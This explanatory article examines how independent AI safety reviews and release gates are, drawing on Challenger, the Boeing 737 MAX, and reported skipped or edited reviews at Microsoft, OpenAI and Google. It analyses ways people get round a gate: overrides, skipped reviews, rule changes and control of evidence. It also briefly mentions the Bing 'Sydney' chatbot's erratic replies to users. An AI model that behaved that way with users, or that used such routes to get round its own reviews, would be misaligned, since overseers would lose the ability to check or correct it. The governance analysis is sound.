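# Independence of safety reviews and release gates in AI development

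## What a release gate is and what makes it independent

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before putting them to use. For example, they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might take harmful actions on its own. Someone then has to read the results and decide whether the work may continue. A release gate is a point at which work on a model may not proceed until a named reviewer or body has approved it. The recorded approval is called a sign-off. Despite its name, a release gate can also come before a training run or before the company's own staff start using a new model.

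OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. The protection such a policy gives depends on who checks compliance and what they can do when a model falls short. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier call the decision to deploy a model decisive because a company can still stop at that point if it cannot reduce the risk. They warn that commercial pressure tempts companies to cut corners, citing Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the launch team controls the review, the same pressure will weaken it.

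### One model, from training to release

In January, the developer of an imaginary model, Heron, wants to start the training run. There is no model to test yet, so the evidence at this gate consists of forecasts: how smaller versions performed, how much computing power the run will use, and how well the company can protect the finished weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The research team supplies nearly all of this evidence. The head of research might decide alone, or a safety committee might. The company can also set checkpoints at which the run pauses while evaluators test the half-trained model, though every idle day on the computing cluster costs money.

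Training ends in April, and the company's engineers want to use Heron for writing code that same week. This is internal use, which means running a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists misuse by staff, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers of unreleased models, and finds that external assessors largely don't cover these dangers. The evidence at this gate therefore comes from the company's own evaluation team. Unless someone has arranged otherwise, the person who decides on internal use may be the manager whose engineers want the tool.

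By July the company has fine-tuned Heron, which means training it further on selected examples, and is ready to sell it. There is more evidence now, including the evaluation team's report on dangerous capabilities. An outside assessor, a person or organisation that the developer does not employ, may also have had some time with the model. The safety team puts the results together in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that releasing Heron is acceptably safe. A committee, the chief executive or the board of directors then decides whether to release it. On launch day the company publishes a system card, the document that reports the safety tests, but readers' criticism of the card comes too late to change the decision.

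An approval at one stage does not carry over to the next. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that fine-tuned versions often have capabilities that the base model lacks, so the April sign-off is weak evidence about the July version of Heron. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic check that the company deployed the same model that evaluators tested. Release can also happen in stages. OpenAI championed this approach, which it called staged release, with GPT-2, an early language model. The developer releases a small version, watches for misuse, and releases larger ones only if it sees no meaningful cases, so each increase in size has its own gate.

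### Questions to put to any gate

A review is independent to the extent that the people who want the work to go ahead cannot determine its result. That is a matter of degree, and a gate can be strong in one respect and hopeless in another. These questions bring out where it stands:

- Who appoints the reviewer, who pays them, and who can dismiss them?
- Who produces the evidence, and who selects what the reviewer sees?
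- Is the finding advisory or binding?
- What happens if nobody decides?
- Who may override the finding, and does someone else see a record of the override?

Meta's Oversight Board has the most elaborate arrangement for appointing and paying members that Schuett and colleagues describe. The board rules on Facebook and Instagram content, but its structure would also suit a board that rules on AI models. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts the board's members. They serve renewable three-year terms, and a committee of the board selects new members, though Meta still appoints the trustees. Google's external advisory council on advanced technology had no such protection, and Google shut it down a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its appointees. A committee of employees is also vulnerable, because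 management can disband it and its members may worry about their careers. Schuett and colleagues recommend that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision.

Even a reviewer with perfect job security depends on whoever supplies the information. A company may withhold information, overstate the reassuring part, deliver it late, or put the important page deep in a long document, and Schuett and colleagues note that it may do so without meaning to. If Heron's reviewers receive 200 pages on a Thursday evening for a Monday launch, they will probably miss what matters, even though nobody has hidden anything from them. The kind of material also matters. An auditor can judge from written procedures alone whether a control is well designed, as Gomez and colleagues explain, but needs interviews, incident records, logs and raw test results to find out whether it works.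 The same holds for a reviewer at a gate.

A review is binding if work cannot proceed without its approval, and advisory if it only makes recommendations. Schuett and colleagues argue that a contract can make an external body's verdicts legally binding, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring one is then a claim for breach of contract. They think it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to give an internal body's verdicts legal force. A gate within a developer is therefore binding only as long as the company follows its own rules, so it matters who can change them. Members of an advisory body can still put pressure on the company by publishing their findings or resigning in protest.

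The fourth question, whether the gate is closed by default, matters when reviewers don't reach a decision. Suppose Heron's safety committee has five members and needs four to vote, but two are on leave in launch week. If the gate is closed by default, Heron can't be released until the committee decides. Otherwise, Heron is released on Monday and the minutes record no objection. Schuett and colleagues point out that a high quorum or a large required majority can bias a board towards inaction. That bias favours caution if the gate is closed by default, and favours the launch if it isn't.

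Every company will want a way to override its reviewers, who can be wrong. In one version that Schuett and colleagues put forward, the directors could overturn an ethics board's decision only with the same voting majority that the ethics board reached, so undoing a two-thirds vote to block would take two thirds of the directors. Outsiders and auditors can later learn only what the record shows. Gomez and colleagues would have auditors read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee to see whether any deployment went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. This check works only if someone wrote the concerns down. An engineer who finds a severe flaw may have a research lead who wants to release anyway and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer needs a way to escalate the concern, which means passing it to someone with more authority, without going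 through that research lead.

### Ways round a gate

Suppose the reviewers conclude in July that Heron gives too much help with attacks on computer networks. The chief executive can read the finding, disagree and launch Heron anyway. This is an override, a decision by someone with the necessary authority to proceed despite the reviewers' finding. It may be the right decision. The finding and the name of the person who overrode it remain on record, and both can come up later if things go wrong.

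The launch team might instead expect the finding and never book the review. It could justify this by describing Heron as a minor update or by citing a competitor's launch on Tuesday. Proceeding without the required review is a skip, and it produces no finding. Something similar happened at Axon, a taser maker that had an ethics board for AI in policing. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

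A rule change alters the requirement so that a model that would have failed now passes. The company might raise the level of hacking ability at which its framework requires extra safeguards, so that Heron falls just below the new threshold. Anyone who checks Heron against the current framework will find that it fully complies. Some rule changes are sensible, because tests become outdated and early thresholds were guesses. Changes made while a model is awaiting a release decision deserve the most scrutiny, especially if the people waiting for that decision proposed them.

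Teams can also bypass a gate without breaking any rule. If the framework covers only "public release", it does not apply to three months of internal use, and perhaps not to a trial with forty business customers. Finally, the launch team can control the time and evidence reviewers get. Reviewers who get two days for tests that need two weeks may well sign off in good faith on evidence that could not have shown the problem.

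Some of these routes are much easier to detect than others. An override is recorded in the file. To find a skip, someone has to compare the company's full list of releases with its list of sign-offs. Only a reader who kept the old version will notice a rule change, and only someone who asks the reviewers what they requested and did not get will notice tight control of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues name deployment without a required safety sign-off as a reason for an unscheduled audit. They say such a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so the model may have been in public use for two months before the board hears the result.

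### What skipping costs

Even a very good gate stops far fewer unsafe releases if many of them skip review. Suppose a hypothetical gate stops 90 of every 100 unsafe releases it reviews. If 20 of 100 unsafe releases skip review, the gate stops 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72. If 50 skip it, because the riskiest launches are also the most rushed, the gate stops 45.

| Unsafe releases that skip the gate | Reviewed | Stopped | Reviewed but missed | Released in total |
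|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 28 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 55 |

In the middle row, a company with infallible reviewers would stop 80, while keeping its current reviewers and ending the skipping would bring the figure back to 90. The difference is larger in the bottom row, where infallible reviewers would raise the figure only from 45 to 50.

The most important skip rate is the share of unsafe releases that skip the gate, but a company does not know which releases are unsafe. Suppose it makes 1,000 releases, of which 100 are unsafe. If 50 of the unsafe releases and 45 of the 900 safe ones skip the gate, the overall skip rate is 9.5%. Management can truthfully tell the board that more than 90% of releases were reviewed, even though the gate can stop at most half of the unsafe ones.

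There is reason to expect this kind of pattern, because a model that is much more capable than the last one is worth more in the market, which makes its release more urgent, and is also more likely to have a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before. The calculation is probably also too optimistic. It assumes that reviewers catch 90% even of the rushed launches that reach them, and it leaves out overrides. If management overturns one in ten of the reviewers' objections, the 72 in the middle row falls to about 65.

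### Who would notice: the Three Lines Model

Reviewers at a gate see only the launches that come to them, so somebody else has to look for the ones that don't. Many companies divide this work according to the Three Lines Model, which developed around banking and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. A video on the IIA's *Statements of Position* page introduces the latest revision, of July 8, 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision keeps the core structure.

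The first line consists of the people who build the product and are responsible for its risks. At Heron's developer, that includes the research lead, who trains the model and must choose its safeguards. The second line advises the builders on risk and challenges them. An internal release gate normally belongs in this line. For example, a risk officer might decide that the hacking tests were too easy and send them back. The third line is internal audit, a team inside the company that tests whether controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it audits. Its members may be employees, hired specialists or a mixture. An auditor could take the year's releases, ask for the sign-off on each, and tell the board which sign-offs are missing.

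*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* suggests that the research team report to the chief executive, the risk team to the board or its risk committee, and internal audit to the board or its audit committee. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, instead places the second line within management, with a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The difference matters a great deal for the risk officer at Heron's gate, because if the chief executive sets her pay and can dismiss her, a direct line to the board will help only when she is prepared to use it.

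Internal audit is better protected, but it does not decide whether a release goes ahead. As Mims summarises the revised model, internal auditors give assurance and advice without taking on management responsibility or authority to decide. This is because an auditor who approved Heron in July cannot credibly audit that approval in December. The IIA requires safeguards where the head of audit does take on second-line duties. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes external auditors and supervisory authorities as more independent still. The most independent reviewers in the model therefore usually act after the decision, while the person who can block a release beforehand works closer to the people she reviews.

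Critics of the model have seen this problem in banks. According to Schuett, they argue that second-line staff are too close to the people who make the profits, adopt their attitude to risk, and often lack the expertise to challenge them. Second-line staff may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Another complaint is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

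The model's popularity does not answer these objections. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence, which covers only internal audit, is a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, and perceived risk may fall for reasons other than greater safety. Schuett thinks the model can plausibly work and that how a company implements it probably matters more than the diagram. For an AI developer, the diagram at least shows whether anyone has the job of comparing releases with sign-offs.

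### Distance and knowledge

An outsider has less to lose by saying no, because she does not work for the manager who promised the launch date and her savings are not in the company's shares. But an insider knows more about the system. Someone on Heron's evaluation team may know that the team ran the hacking tests with a crude set-up because the better one was not ready, so the score understates what the model can do. An outsider who sees only the score in a table would not know this.

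Gomez and colleagues find the same trade-off in auditing. In-house auditors follow a system over years and learn how its controls work from day to day, but people outside the company may accuse them of judging their own work. An external team looks more independent but knows less about the developer's technology and culture, so it has more trouble telling whether a control works in practice or only on paper. Schuett and colleagues reach a similar view of ethics boards. External boards wait longer for information, while members of internal boards have less protection when they take unpopular positions.

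Whether a reviewer is on the developer's payroll is only a rough guide to how independent they are. An outside firm that also sells consulting to the developer risks losing that business if it refuses to sign off. An employee whom only the board can dismiss may risk little by refusing, provided she is not reviewing safeguards she helped design. An AI reviewer has no salary to lose, but it may make the same errors as the model it reviews. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) notes that independence "does not mean complete isolation". The IIA represents internal auditors and has an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to see how anyone could review a model like Heron without talking to the people who built it.

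Close contact with a developer can also make reviewers less independent. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some members of an ethics board could sit in on research meetings, where they would learn how the company works and whom to trust. But if critics are right, this kind of contact is also how second-line staff in banks came to share the risk-takers' outlook. A developer can avoid some of that by giving an outsider the right to demand documents, interview staff and run her own tests on the model, without having her join its meetings. This access creates a security risk, because each additional person who can reach the weights or knows exactly how the safeguards work is another possible source of leaks.

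## Overruled engineers on Challenger and delegated approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

Outsiders rarely see the internal record of a safety decision at an AI company. In spaceflight and aviation, official inquiries have obtained such records after fatal accidents. The space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX had both passed a safety review. Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

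### How Challenger's seals passed review

NASA's release gate for shuttle flights had four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their own parts were ready to fly (Level IV). Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those certificates (Level III), followed by the shuttle programme manager (Level II) and the Associate Administrator for Space Flight (Level I). The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that NASA had followed this procedure, but the paperwork did not mention the problem that destroyed the shuttle.

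That problem was in the solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the hot gas inside. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some of the rings or leaked past the first ring in a pair (blow-by). After a bad case in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, but nobody at Level II or Level I heard about this one.

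Other safeguards had already weakened. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Level III to report most flight safety problems to Level II, a change that the safety director at Johnson Space Center had proposed to streamline the system. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, told the Presidential Commission that he wanted to close the problem "because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items off the list. Five days before the launch, Marshall's staff entered the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but it kept the constraint from coming up as an open item in Challenger's review.

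### The call on the eve of launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked the engineers to prepare a recommendation. He wanted the decision to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

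The main conference call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol, Marshall and the launch site. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, argued that cold rubber is harder and takes longer to move into position and seal the joint. This delay mattered because the joint flexes as pressure builds. If the first ring failed within 170 milliseconds of ignition, the second could be expected to seal, but the chance that it would seal fell quickly after that, so a slow first ring could fail without a reliable backup.

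Boisjoly's best evidence was the January 1985 flight at 53°F, after which he had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had leaked past a ring (blow-by). Someone on the call objected that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had much more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how cold affects the rings' ability to spring back.

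Figures that already existed would have helped him. The managers compared only the flights that had suffered O-ring damage, and among those there was no clear pattern by temperature. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, the picture changed:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

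If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the data, but it is still much stronger evidence than soot in one joint.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said the shuttle might not fly until April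 with a 53°F limit.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's people talked privately for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, using a sketch and photographs, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said that a management decision was necessary and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers.

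The managers had some evidence for their argument. In tests, the rings had sealed even with cuts more than twice as deep as the worst erosion any flight had caused in the joints between segments. The managers also expected the second ring to hold if the first did not. But Mulloy later testified that the damage tests had run at ordinary temperatures. Two other tests at 30°F had gone well, though they used a full-size ring in a test device rather than a real joint. These results left Boisjoly's question about timing in the cold unanswered.

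At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster then sent a signed fax.

NASA did not override Thiokol, whose managers had overridden their own engineers. Hardy had promised not to launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect made Thiokol's review binding, so the launch depended on Thiokol changing its mind. Mulloy denied telling the company to reconsider, and Mason said the remarks from Marshall hadn't made much difference to him. But the Presidential Commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

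### Who had to prove what

Normally Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and his team could not prove that the motor would fail. He admitted that he should have noticed the reversal but hadn't. Boisjoly described the meeting the same way.

Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints held on the day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly actually claimed that the cold took the joints outside the tested range. That would have been enough to stop the launch under the usual burden of proof, which made not launching the default.

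The next morning, Rockwell, the contractor for the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carries the crew), also raised a safety concern. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell's representative told NASA the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal. The Presidential Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous and found that ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

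### Who was never told

The people with the authority to stop the countdown did not know that Thiokol had first said no.

| Official | What he knew before launch |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz (Level III) | Heard the whole call, except for Thiokol's private discussion |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall, outside the chain of launch decisions | Heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it |
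| Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager (Level II) | Did not know of the objection |
| Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator (Level I) | Did not know of the objection |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Did not know of the objection |

Reinartz's deputy had urged him early in the evening to alert Aldrich. Reinartz told the Commission that the decision not to escalate was his. He and Mulloy called Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m., but only to discuss the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea. Mulloy later explained that the seals were a Level III issue and that Thiokol and Marshall had settled it. No launch rule covered joint temperature, so in his view a launch at 26°F needed no waiver from above. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. He said this with hindsight, but the Commission also thought a launch highly unlikely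 if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

Nobody had invited a safety officer to the call, which surprised the Presidential Commission. One from Marshall probably would not have helped much, because backing Boisjoly would have meant contradicting a superior. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware and whose deputy was Hardy.

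### A technical authority outside the programme

The Presidential Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, with a head who reported directly to NASA's Administrator. NASA created both the office and the post. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up while returning to Earth after foam had damaged its wing during launch, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), found that the head of the new office had never had direct authority over safety work across the agency. Safety staff at NASA's centres still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors had pointed this out in 1990, and NASA had not changed it.

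The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also discussed a 2002 proposal to give an independent safety office one of "three keys" to each launch, with NASA and the main contractor holding the others. It thought the proposal imperfect but agreed that someone independent should be able to stop launch preparations. The board's own recommendation applied earlier in the process. It called for an independent technical authority, with its own funding, to be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, as he did six times, and would have had to ask an engineer who had no launch date to meet.

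NASA set up the authority within its Chief Engineer's office. It appointed senior engineers as "warrant holders" for particular systems and disciplines and paid for the work from a general headquarters fund. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as a programme manager. This can stop a manager from waiving a requirement alone, but if the manager and warrant holder disagree, somebody above them has to decide. A task group that assessed NASA's return to flight judged in its report, posted on SpaceRef, that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. According to critical observations on the same effort, also on SpaceRef, poor leadership made it slower and more expensive than necessary. In 2017 NASA began reviewing whether its technical authorities still did what the board had intended, according to minutes from NASA (2018).

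### Boeing employees who approved Boeing's work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency doesn't have the staff to check every component, so it delegates much of the work. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who check designs and test results and approve them on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but they are paid by the company whose work they approve.

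According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. It was the twelfth version of the 737, and Boeing wanted pilots of the previous version to need little extra training to fly it. The new aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single sensor. During development Boeing extended MCAS to work at lower speeds, but the FAA officials who set the training requirements did not learn of this until after the first of the aircraft's two crashes. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading activated it, and the crews could not regain control.

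The committee's majority staff wrote the final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), so it is not bipartisan. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the committee's investigators blamed the crashes on engineering failures, deception by Boeing and serious errors in government oversight. Delegation left the FAA little chance of noticing deception by omission, because the agency relied on Boeing both to do much of the checking and to tell it what needed checking.

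In a letter reported by Claims Journal (2020), members of Congress said the committee had found that problems with the ODA system "played key contributing roles" in both crashes. The letter also cited a government inspector general's report, which said the FAA had written to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA's letters were letters of investigation, which open an inquiry and do not establish that anyone applied such pressure, but they show that the FAA had reason to ask whether the people approving Boeing's work on the agency's behalf were free to refuse.

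In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve each new member of a large manufacturer's ODA unit and bars the company's supervisors from interfering with the members' work. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command. Congress kept the delegation system, so manufacturers still pay the people who approve their designs.

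### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Boeing's ODA staff could check an airliner against published FAA requirements, which engineers have refined over decades of flights and accidents. An AI developer's reviewers mostly compare a model with thresholds that the developer wrote itself, using tests that may be only a few months old. They may also have no earlier case that resembles the model, whereas even Boisjoly, who lacked the data he wanted, had 24 flights of similar boosters to learn from.

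Aviation also has regulators that can act after a mistake. They grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and it was still grounded in July 2020. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, neither the company nor a regulator can recall every copy.

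## Skipped, edited and self-assessed reviews at Microsoft, Google and Meta

Most of what outsiders know about safety reviews at Microsoft, Google and Meta comes from leaks, former employees and company spokespeople, and the companies dispute some of it.

### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and uses its models in Microsoft products, so a new model can reach the public through either company. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before that happens. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and the board was supposed to review any model that crossed one before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a search engine. Microsoft wrote that the board's processes dated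 from 2021 and that the companies had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

Having two companies on the board might have made it harder for one launch team to get its way, but both companies stood to gain from a quick release. Microsoft also ran the search engine, Bing, so once it had a copy of the model, the board's refusal would stop a launch only if Microsoft complied.

The first public sign of trouble was a November 2022 post on a Microsoft support forum, in which someone in India complained about rude replies from a Bing chatbot called Sydney. Few people noticed until February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the same chatbot declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India seemed to have encountered similar behavior months earlier. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun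 testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", but this left unclear which model Indian users were talking to in late 2022.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April, said that Microsoft had skipped a review. He told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval. He said the board found out about the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely.

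Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It draws on memos in which OpenAI staff had collected alleged deceptions by Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, the investigation also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam adds that after the investigation appeared,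 Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a chatbot on Bing users in India | Microsoft confirmed this in 2023 |
| The 2022 test used GPT-4 | Microsoft denied it in 2024 and, according to Madhyamam, confirmed it in 2026 |
| The safety board had not approved the test | Kokotajlo and the New Yorker allege it; Microsoft's reported confirmation does not extend to this point |
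| OpenAI had advised against the test | The New Yorker alleges it |
| The board learned of the test and let the wider launch go ahead | Kokotajlo alleges it; Microsoft says a predecessor board approved the 2023 launch |

If Bing did contain GPT-4 in 2022, the rest of Shaw's statement does little to defend Microsoft, because the only approval he described was for a release in early 2023. The users were members of the public who did not know they were trying an unreleased model, and the companies' own description of the board covers downstream deployment as well as release. Both facts weaken the argument Microsoft could still make that a limited test was not a release. The rules may have been looser in 2022. Shaw spoke of a predecessor to the board, while Microsoft had written that it set up the joint board's processes in 2021, and neither statement gives the date when the board's approval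 became compulsory.

The test produced useful evidence. Three months before the new Bing launched in February 2023, Microsoft had received a complaint about the behaviour that later put Sydney on a newspaper's front page. A reviewer with access to the Indian chat logs could have asked how often such replies occurred and what had changed since. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft of the risks of putting a chatbot based on unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. Because it came from a business partner, the warning was only advisory, and Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

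According to Madhyamam, OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test informally, when someone told board member Tasha McCauley about it after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff or Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI.

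### Which GPT-4 features had the board approved?

A second dispute concerns what Altman told OpenAI's directors about the joint safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

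Toner has made a broader version of this complaint herself. She was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she left the board when he returned a few days later. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, in which she said that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and misrepresented events at the company. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’* reports that she also said he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it "basically impossible" for them to judge how well those processes worked.

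Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board by then, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to an independent review of Altman's dismissal that found the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security. This finding is compatible with Toner's account, because her complaint was that she could not rely on what Altman told the board, not that GPT-4 was dangerous. Taylor's reply, as Silicon UK reports it, does not resolve the question of the three enhancements.

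The joint board came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked an expert on nonprofit boards, David Schizer, about this, and Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove his facts, so his answer is not evidence that Altman did it. Hagey's reporting supports the claim that Altman gave false information about the need for a review, but does not establish whether a review took place. In her account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the joint board, but the company's top lawyer told Murati he had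 said no such thing.

Murati said more generally in her recorded testimony at the trial that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

All of these disputes are about facts that good record-keeping would settle. If the joint safety board had sent each sign-off directly to OpenAI's directors, Toner could have counted the approved enhancements, and McCauley could have seen that nobody had approved a test in India. Instead, the directors depended on the chief executive, who was also the person most committed to releasing the models, to tell them what the safety board had decided.

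### Bard's edited risk assessment

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google hurried to produce a rival, Bard. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that companies such as Google skipped internal safety procedures in the months after ChatGPT's release. Bard did undergo a review, but what happened to the result is disputed.

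A Google employee who tried Bard before launch called it a "pathological liar", according to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Bard also gave advice on scuba diving and on landing a plane that staff thought could get someone killed. In February 2023 an employee posted an internal message asking the company not to launch it. Almost 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed.

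Google's Responsible Innovation team, led by Jen Gennai, was responsible for the formal review. In March, two of her reviewers submitted a risk evaluation. They recommended against Bard's imminent release because they did not think it was ready, according to two people familiar with the process cited by The New York Times. The same people said Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to the public later that month.

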